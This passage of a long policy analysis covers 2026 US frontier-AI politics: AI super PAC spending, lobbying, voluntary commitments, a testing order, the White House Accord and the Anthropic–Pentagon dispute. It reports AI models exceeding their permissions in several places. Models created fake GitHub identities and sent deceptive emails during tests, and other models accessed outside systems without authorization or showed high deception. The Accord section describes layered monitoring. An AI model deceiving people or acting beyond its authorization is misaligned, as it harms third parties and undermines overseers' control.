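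In the missing experiment, researchers would describe the same rule to everyone, such as 60 days of outside testing before a frontier model's release. One group would read only the description, a second would also read that Trump supports the rule and Democratic leaders oppose it, and a third would read that Trump opposes it and Democratic leaders support it. To detect a 10-point change reliably, researchers would need about 400 Republicans and 400 Democrats in each group, or 2,400 people in all. If Republican support fell sharply in the third group, the narrow partisan gaps on safety testing would probably widen as soon as Trump campaigned against it. If Republican support barely moved, Republicans in Congress would have less to fear from their own voters when they defied the president on AI.

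## Campaign money, lobbying and the 2026 elections

Members of Congress must consider donors as well as voters. In 2026, the largest AI donors gave through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Two rival networks of these committees disagreed about AI regulation, and each supported candidates from both parties.

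### The rival networks and Meta's committees

The super PAC Leading the Future, founded in August 2025, had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Nearly all of it came from four people. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. News reports often use a higher figure, $125 million for 2025 alone, which NOTUS explains is the network's own count and includes affiliated nonprofits. The super PAC itself declared $50.3 million for 2025 to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which collects campaign accounts.

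Leading the Future passes most of its money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Leading the Future wants a single national framework for AI. According to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), its co-leader Josh Vlasto denied that the group opposes all state laws and said it supported New York's RAISE Act in the weaker form that became law.

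Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the rival network, which wants stronger safeguards. Its parent, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. It funds three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and Public First, which supports both. The group has fought attempts to override state laws, though Carson told CNBC that overriding them would be natural if Congress passed comprehensive federal rules.

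Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that the company had ruled out using the first gift for campaign ads, which many news organizations had assumed it would fund. In the July announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that both gifts were for public education and policy work. It argued that governments should be able to verify companies' safety claims and block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Critics cited by the spending tracker Citation Needed suspect that the policies Anthropic promotes would also help its business.

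The restriction does not completely separate Anthropic's money from the campaign. Nonprofits of this kind usually have to keep election work below half of their spending, so each dollar spent on education lets the group spend almost a dollar of other people's money on elections. Most of those other donors are anonymous. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* traced at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to the super PACs. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it on campaigns.

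Meta's own committees had spent much less, $1.9 million by 22 June, on the races tracked in *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026).

### Totals and party split

The table combines near-final totals and results from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* with Citation Needed's breakdown of FEC data in July.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
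|---|---|---|
| Total for the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million (its own figure) |
| Supporting Democrats, to July | $7.2 million (29%) | $15.6 million (75%) |
| Supporting Republicans, to July | $9.3 million (38%) | $4.7 million (23%) |
| Opposing Democrats, to July | $8.0 million (33%) | None |
| Opposing Republicans, to July | None | $0.1 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

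The two totals add up to about $117 million, but federal records show much less direct spending on candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts spending in the primaries at $50.7 million. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises the same analysis, reports that the networks had spent another $8.5 million on the general election by 26 October. The rest probably includes late spending, state races, overheads and issue advertising.

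Public First appears to favor Democrats heavily because more than $13 million of its spending supported Alex Bores in a Democratic primary. In all other races combined, it had spent more on Republicans than on Democrats by July. Neither network therefore fits the prediction that each side of the AI debate would fund mainly one party.

Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and that most of the Brockmans' $50 million also went to Republican campaigns. These donors may prefer Republicans, or they may prefer whichever party holds power. Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic funder, broke with the group in October and started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats. If the other donors follow now that Democrats have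 won Congress, it will seem more likely that they prefer whichever party holds power.

### Alex Bores's primary

The networks' most expensive contest was in New York's 12th congressional district, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. Bores, a state assemblyman, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, largely because he had pushed for a stronger version of the law, according to CNBC. Groups concerned about AI safety spent more than $19 million supporting him, including the $13 million from Jobs and Democracy.

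Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June, 35% to 39%, with most votes counted. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* gives several reasons not to credit Leading the Future with his defeat. Lasher had at least $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg and the support of Governor Kathy Hochul and Jerry Nadler, the district's longtime representative. Bores's chances on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before the vote. The attacks brought him national publicity and drew the money from his allies, so the two networks' effects are hard to separate.

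Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either AI company. Leading the Future appeared to have succeeded in the race, but OpenAI employees objected to its involvement, and Brockman then withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to the group.

### Why a win rate says little

Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, but many of those candidates were likely to win anyway. The group supported Trump-endorsed Senate candidates in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma, two of them clear frontrunners, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

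Suppose a donor supports 38 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and 10 who each have a 50% chance. The donor should expect about 41 winners out of 48 even if the money has no effect (38 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.5 = 41.1).

Leading the Future did badly in races where its help might have mattered. Two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican who lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Leading the Future also supported the Republican House candidates Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout, who both lost. Republicans lost across the country, so these defeats don't prove that the money was useless.

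A better test would compare candidates who received money with those who did not, among candidates whom forecasters had rated equally beforehand. To measure influence on policy, researchers would also have to compare how similar members later voted on AI bills. Winning candidates do not always support their donors' positions. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, Florida's Republican governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. But the money may also have deterred some politicians from proposing AI rules, an effect that election results would not show.

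The winners can't claim much of a mandate on AI from these campaigns. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the ads often didn't mention AI at all. Think Big praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's MAGA movement, while American Mission promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

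Both networks were small by the year's standards. Their announced totals equal about 1% of the $11.87 billion that the federal races cost, according to CBS News' *Conservative donors injected record cash into the midterms. It didn't pay off*. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million.

### Federal lobbying

Companies also lobby Congress and federal agencies, regardless of who wins elections. The table draws on Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*, digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

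| Company | 2023–2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Among the three leading spenders on AI lobbying in 2025 | $5.9 million in July–September |
| Google | Usually more than $3 million a quarter | About $6.5 million in January–June |
| Microsoft | At least $2 million every quarter | About $5 million in January–June |
| Nvidia | $0.64 million in 2024; $6 million in 2025 | $6.04 million in January–September |
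| Anthropic | Just over $1 million in its largest quarter of 2025 | $5.64 million in January–September |
| OpenAI | Never more than $1 million in a quarter | $3.75 million in January–September |

Nvidia uses a different legal definition of lobbying from OpenAI and Anthropic, so its figures are not strictly comparable with theirs. Its 2026 total may also be too high. Infobae's figures imply that Nvidia spent about $2.5 million in January–March, but UA.News reports that the company's quarterly spending first passed $2 million in July–September.

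Google and Microsoft spent about as much on lobbying as in previous years, while the AI developers were catching up. Anthropic outspent OpenAI in a year when it was in open conflict with the administration. Lobbying totals are a poor measure of a company's standing with the White House, since a company in trouble has more reason to hire lobbyists.

The filings list the bills and agencies involved. Anthropic's, for example, lists the AI OVERWATCH Act and Trump's order renaming AI. Companies do not have to disclose what they asked for or how much they spent on each bill, and a chief executive's private call to the president adds little to the spending totals.

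Super PAC disclosures also have gaps. In an FEC complaint, the watchdog Campaign Legal Center alleges that American Mission and Think Big each sent more than 90% of their spending through two Delaware corporations, hiding which firms made the ads (Bloomberg Government, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*, 2026). Leading the Future says its methods are legal, and the FEC has too few members to rule on the complaint.

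### Gifts tied to the president

Inaugural committees may accept unlimited donations, including from companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inaugural fund, according to the Brennan Center, and Tools for Humanity, another company he co-founded, gave $5 million to MAGA Inc., the main pro-Trump super PAC. Brockman gave MAGA Inc. $25 million in 2025. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) stresses that this gift was personal and did not come from OpenAI. On 17 October 2026, the Brockmans and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sat with Trump at a MAGA Inc. dinner in Florida.

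Donors to the White House ballroom include Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir, according to OpenSecrets. Trump gave a dinner for nearly 130 donors and company representatives on 15 October 2025. Much less is known about the amounts each company gave. The Campaign Legal Center alleges that at least 35 companies, including Meta and Palantir, failed to properly disclose gifts to the ballroom and Trump's other projects, according to Jacobin's *Dark Money Is Flowing Into Trump’s Legacy Projects* (2026).

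Many ballroom donors already had ways to reach the administration. CBS News found that one lobbying firm, Miller Strategies, represented six of them, including Apple, Micron and Palantir. The ballroom's fundraisers also approached companies that had paid for Trump's campaign and inauguration, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Ballroom Fundraising Taps Cash From Crypto, Tech Allies* (2025). These overlapping ties would make it hard to trace a favorable decision to any one gift.

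The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, argues in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that the industry's early spending on Trump brought clear "returns" in influence over policy. The timing makes this hard to establish. Republicans promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's AI order, before the inaugural gifts, and the White House published its AI Action Plan three months before the ballroom dinner. Alphabet, Microsoft and Palantir submitted recommendations for the plan, but anyone else in industry or academia could do the same, and the plan helped AI companies whether or not they had donated.

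None of these accounts documents an official making a decision in exchange for a gift. Fotak and colleagues' tariff study found a detectable effect from campaign donations but not from inaugural donations. Evidence of favoritism would have to come from the treatment of individual companies and from records that the new Democratic committee chairs may now demand.

### Whether AI moved votes

In an NBC News exit poll, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to MeriTalk. Among all voters the share was 56%, but more voters cited government corruption, the cost of living, the war with Iran or immigration enforcement, according to the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*. Annenberg found a similar gap between the parties on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI.

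Exit polls are weak evidence of what changed voters' minds. A voter who would have chosen the Democrat anyway can still say AI was a major factor. The question also combined AI with data centers, so someone worried about electricity bills would count the same as someone worried about losing control of a frontier model.

Local ballots offer clearer evidence on data centers. The Center for AI Safety's tally shows that residents backed restrictions or rejected new projects in 44 of the 45 votes with complete counts. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from bans to zoning and approval rules. Opposition is also likely to be strong already in towns that hold such votes. The campaigns were mostly about noise, environmental damage and utility bills, so the results are a poor guide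 to support for testing or licensing AI models.

Several Democrats who made AI or data centers part of their campaigns won. Sherrod Brown used unease about data centers against a Republican senator in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa used it in the race for governor of Texas. Manny Rutinel, who sponsored Colorado's AI discrimination law, and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law, won House seats with Public First's help. WilmerHale noted that candidates in both parties campaigned on AI's effects on jobs, children and utility bills.

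Democrats won in many kinds of places, including a Kansas Senate seat they had last won in 1932, and some in the industry called the election a verdict on Trump. The issue of AI may have moved some votes within this wider Democratic victory, especially near planned data centers, but nobody has yet compared Democrats who ran on AI with Democrats in similar districts who did not.

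## Presidential orders and voluntary agreements with companies

Congress has debated frontier AI laws but passed none, while Presidents Biden and Trump have negotiated directly with the companies. Each obtained written promises that no court can enforce. Biden added a mandatory reporting rule three months after obtaining his, while Trump has so far kept to voluntary terms.

### Biden's voluntary commitments

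On 21 July 2023, Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House to announce eight commitments. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) says officials were already preparing an executive order.

The companies agreed to red-team major new models with help from outside experts, protect unreleased model weights, and publish reports on each model's abilities and limits. They intended these promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

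In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre called the commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding rules. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, was more sceptical, telling Tech Brew (2023) that the companies wanted to help develop "the test by which they will be graded".

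Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats, and scored all 16 companies on evidence they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

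The scores measure disclosure better than conduct, because a company that guarded its model weights well but kept the details secret would score zero, just like a company that guarded them poorly. Wang and colleagues found that the White House had created no way to monitor the promises, so outsiders could not tell the two apart. OpenAI's high score is also weak evidence of safety, since its models broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

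### The order Trump refused to sign in May 2026

Ben Buchanan, who helped write the companies' 2023 voluntary commitments, says Biden issued Executive Order 14110 because officials knew commitments alone would not be enough (Sanger, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, 2026). Trump revoked the order in January 2025 but left the companies' commitments in place. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) reports that his next AI orders concerned education, cybersecurity and exports. He then turned to state laws in December 2025.

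The administration took up testing again in spring 2026, after Anthropic warned that its most advanced model, Mythos, could greatly strengthen cyberattacks on banks, hospitals and other essential services. Anthropic employees discussed Mythos and possible presidential action with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Indian Express reported that, according to a US official, these talks helped Trump's team develop the June order. Anthropic was in an open dispute with the Defense Department at the time.

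Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May in front of company executives. He called off the event hours beforehand, telling reporters he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China, PBS reported. A newsletter article, *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk had each spoken to Trump since the previous evening, and that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had also intervened. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, also mentions reports that Sacks had raised concerns.

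Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June without a ceremony. BGR called it scaled back, while Tech Policy Press called the earlier draft nearly identical. Both descriptions could be right if the main change was a shorter government review period. The draft allowed up to 90 days, according to the newsletter, and the final order allows up to 30.

If the newsletter is right, two chief executives and a former official helped change a general policy in less than a day. But Trump had opposed federal burdens on AI developers since returning to office, and might have objected to the draft anyway.

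### How the testing framework works

Trump gave main responsibility for the framework to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks. They had 60 days to design it.

Under the White House order, Alder Systems, the hypothetical developer, could ask the government whether the NSA counted its new model as a "covered frontier model". If so, Alder could let the government examine the model before sharing it with "trusted partners". Alder and the government would choose these partners together, aiming to strengthen the security of essential services before hackers could use similar tools. Alder could decline to take part at any stage.

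The order's clause against mandatory licensing does not limit the government's powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic the same month.

Officials presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on 4 August, and those present agreed to it. The administration does not plan to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes its terms from news reports and people familiar with the process. The framework reportedly covers closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Officials had not clearly defined either condition.

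Developers submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and officials from several agencies review them in high-security environments. The companies' own employees may have limited access to the models during the review. That would address a gap in many earlier proposals, which let companies use powerful models internally before outside testing was finished.

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. Their developers avoid a possible delay, but some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The excluded models include the Chinese ones that most worry US officials, although Chinese developers would probably not volunteer for an American review.

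People with opposing views on regulation have criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, said a rulebook known only to the companies "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than Biden's. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to run the reviews in public. The choice of trusted partners is especially open to favoritism, because early access to a leading model is valuable and the public cannot see how officials choose.

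Outsiders also have little way of knowing which models developers have submitted since August or what reviewers found. NIST has published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, but it contains little information about how American developers have used the framework.

Britain's AI Security Institute has been more open. It disclosed that during its cybersecurity tests in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These included creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards, so the results are a poor guide to how often released products would do the same.

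### The White House Accord of September 2026

In mid-September, after a series of such incidents, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development. He wanted federal rules requiring transparency, outside audits and permanent evaluators inside every American frontier company. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed to embedded evaluators, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

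About two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump hosted a lunch for technology executives and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six of them. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The one-page text, most of which appears in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, describes four layers of control:

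1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. It looks for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and ensures that models do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
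4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the process and receives reports from the people running and checking the controls.

The clause on hacking followed disclosures by three of the signatories. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which its models accessed other organizations' systems without permission.

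Hindustan Times reported that Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, AMD's Lisa Su, and Palantir's Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar attended but did not sign. Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir had joined Biden's commitments, but xAI had not. Microsoft builds frontier models, so the six signatories do not include every company whose conduct matters.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It has no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance, according to The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Companies don't have to publish their audits (PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*), and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or testing method.

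In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding national security agreements with companies objects to the pact's wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, but the only thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly about standards. They say in the closing lines that they are committed to the controls, but a company with weak controls could still claim to have kept its word.

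Sanger reports that the companies promised to embed outside experts with the power to blow the whistle. The text of the commitment is weaker, since an occasional visit from an outside auditor would satisfy it.

Officials added deadlines on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December the six companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors, and announce how they will put controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" for their board committees to have met to review compliance. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist. The White House called these "internal standards", so each company could meet the deadline with a different set.

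### The 2023 and 2026 texts compared

| Subject | Biden's commitments, 2023 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | In July, models more powerful than any yet released; in September, models more powerful than the signatory's own best | "Frontier models", without a definition |
| Testing | Red-teaming by staff and outside experts, including for self-replication and bias | Monitoring during training and deployment, including for unintended hacking |
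| Checks on the company | Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | Internal team, external auditor and board committee |
| Model weights | Protection against hackers and insiders | No clause |
| Sharing information | With other companies and governments | Regular meetings among the companies on standards |
| Publication | Reports on significant new models | No clause |
| AI-generated content | Watermarks or other ways to identify it | No clause |
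| Social aims | Research on bias, privacy and children's safety; work on problems such as cancer | No clause |
| Future law | Promises last until similar regulations take effect | Companies say legislation "may make sense" over time |

Biden's text covers more subjects and is more specific about testing and publication. Trump's is more specific about who must check the company's work, and it calls for companies to monitor their models during training and deployment.

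Party priorities probably explain some of the omissions. Trump's officials had already dropped content authentication from the federal testing center's tasks and wanted references to diversity removed from NIST's guidance. Party explains the choice of voluntary promises less well, because presidents of both parties started with them. The parties differed more over what came next, since Biden's officials described their agreement as a step towards binding obligations.

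### Who runs AI policy

Since 2025, authority over frontier AI has moved from the Commerce Department towards the White House and the security agencies. The table draws on the text of the June order, The Indian Express, Sanger, and Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

| Official | Post | Role in frontier AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | White House AI czar until early 2026 | Advised Trump on AI; outside participant in the task force since October 2026 |
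| Michael Kratsios | President's science adviser | Advises on the testing framework and on which models it covers |
| Howard Lutnick | Commerce secretary | Reshaped the testing center in June 2025; only a consulting role in the 2026 framework, through NIST |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary | Shares the lead on the framework; leads a clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI |
| Sean Cairncross | National cyber director | Advises on the framework; held talks with Anthropic about Mythos |
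| Susie Wiles | White House chief of staff | Advises on the framework through Cairncross; receives the task force's report with Trump |
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | AI czar and head of the task force since October 2026 |

The change of president in January 2025 had the clearest effect, because developers' duty to report large training runs ended with Biden's order. Changes of adviser are harder to interpret. After Sacks left the White House in early 2026, the administration signed new testing agreements on 5 May and drafted an order with a longer review than Trump eventually accepted. Sacks may have been holding back federal testing, but Anthropic's warnings about Mythos, which came in the same months, are at least as good an explanation. Sacks's reported intervention on 21 May suggests that access to Trump mattered more than holding a post.

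Replacing Collin Burns, a less senior official, as director of the federal testing center seems to have changed little. The center still added three developers to its agreements within weeks of his removal.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, with Clayton as chair. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Defense Department's research chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the possible harm from excessive regulation. If that period began with the announcement, the report is due about 1 February 2027.

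Hindustan Times reports that the task force's charter proposes examining whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Many Democrats want this requirement, so the parties may be closer on incident reporting than Trump's praise for "self-policing" suggests. Trahan objected that the task force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

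Under Clayton, the administration has added deadlines to an agreement that had none. The change of official may have contributed, but so may the continuing reports of AI incidents and the Republicans' defeat in November.

Access to Trump does not guarantee companies protection from investigation. According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter, Ferguson attended Trump's lunch with the companies, and the next day the FTC disclosed an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and others that had been under way for weeks. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) expects the agency to compel testimony from executives. The investigation gives companies another reason to stay on good terms with officials.

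### Fast agreements and their costs

Supporters of voluntary agreements argue that they can be reached quickly. The Accord followed Amodei's call for a slowdown by about two weeks, whereas Congress has spent three years on frontier AI without passing a law. Sacks called the Accord "far better than waiting years" for an international agreement. Amodei, who wanted much more, called it "a start" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

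Companies also know things about their models that officials don't. The National Law Review argues that a law prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete, and that independent audits are already a familiar tool in finance and health care. A developer may also put safety ahead of a release without a legal order. OpenAI stopped work on GPT-6.1 Astra because it showed high levels of deception, though this happened shortly before the Accord and so cannot be credited to it.

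Opponents reply that companies will write rules that suit them. AI Central argues that the signatories already had all four layers, so smaller competitors would bear most of the new costs if Congress turned the Accord into law. Legislators could reduce that problem by exempting smaller developers, as Illinois does with its audit requirement, but they could do less about a private framework whose terms smaller developers have never seen.

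Regular meetings between competitors also carry a legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development. Companies that wanted to agree on a slower pace might therefore need Congress to protect them.

The other weakness is that either side can withdraw. A signatory can leave the Accord without paying a fine, and Trump or a later president can revoke the June order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's. The new Congress would have to pass a law to change that, but Jones Walker expects its committees to examine the voluntary reviews of unreleased models. The committees could demand the unpublished framework and its list of trusted partners, which would show whether officials had treated similar companies alike.

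## The Anthropic dispute: contract, blacklisting, export control and court rulings

A federal appeals court ruled that the Pentagon could keep treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined Trump in signing the White House Accord. The Pentagon's decision is the best-documented government decision about a single frontier AI company, because Anthropic sued and officials had to give judges their reasons.

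### From contract to ultimatum

Neither side disputes most of the early history, which Judge Rita Lin set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, in 2024. The Defense Department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a Congressional Research Service paper by Harris and Cho, reports that three other AI companies received contracts of the same size.

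Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking. They had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

In fall 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services, so any supplier that refused the clause could expect to lose business.

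From December to March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the department's research chief, exchanged draft contract language by email. Amodei also published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth said publicly that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

They met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the whole government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential. On 26 February, Amodei said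 publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

### The orders of 27 February and the two designations

Seventy-three minutes before Hegseth's deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, allowing six months for departments such as Defense to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer that supplies the military from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

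The formal paperwork followed. Michael completed a four-page risk memo on 2 March, and on 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws:

- **10 U.S.C. § 3252** lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. Congress passed it in 2010 out of concern about attacks through a global supply chain.
- **41 U.S.C. § 4713**, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security, lets federal agencies exclude suppliers from contracts and subcontracts.

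On 9 March, Anthropic challenged the first designation and the public orders before Lin in San Francisco. It challenged the second designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

The first rulings went in opposite directions. On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking the orders and the first designation until she could decide the case. On 8 April, the appeals court refused to suspend the second designation in the meantime. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military suppliers during a war. The war with Iran had begun within days of the February orders.

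### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argues that elected officials and the law should set the limits on military force. In Hegseth's view, a company whose unelected executives add their own limits is trying to take "veto power" over operations.

Officials also feared that Claude would fail when troops depended on it, and they cited three incidents. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Michael said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. During a missile attack, even a short wait for an answer could lead to deaths. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation when speaking to one of the department's software vendors.

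In the March memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued instead that the company might secretly build limits reflecting "its moral and policy judgments" into a future version. The department's testers might miss those limits because nobody can fully inspect how a model reaches its answers.

The department argued that ending its own contract would not have been enough, because other contractors build Claude into products they sell to the military. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made a similar case after Lin's final ruling. His main objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) is that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty if it "reserves control over lawful military uses".

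### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and would endanger both troops and civilians. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not fully cover them. Claude might also collect more information about Americans than the user had intended.

The company pointed out that the department had accepted both limits for two years while praising Claude and granting it high security approvals. The department's records show no supply chain concern about Anthropic before 2 March. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

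The answer to the fear of sabotage was that once Claude is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot see what users ask, change the model or shut it down. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it. The two limits existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them.

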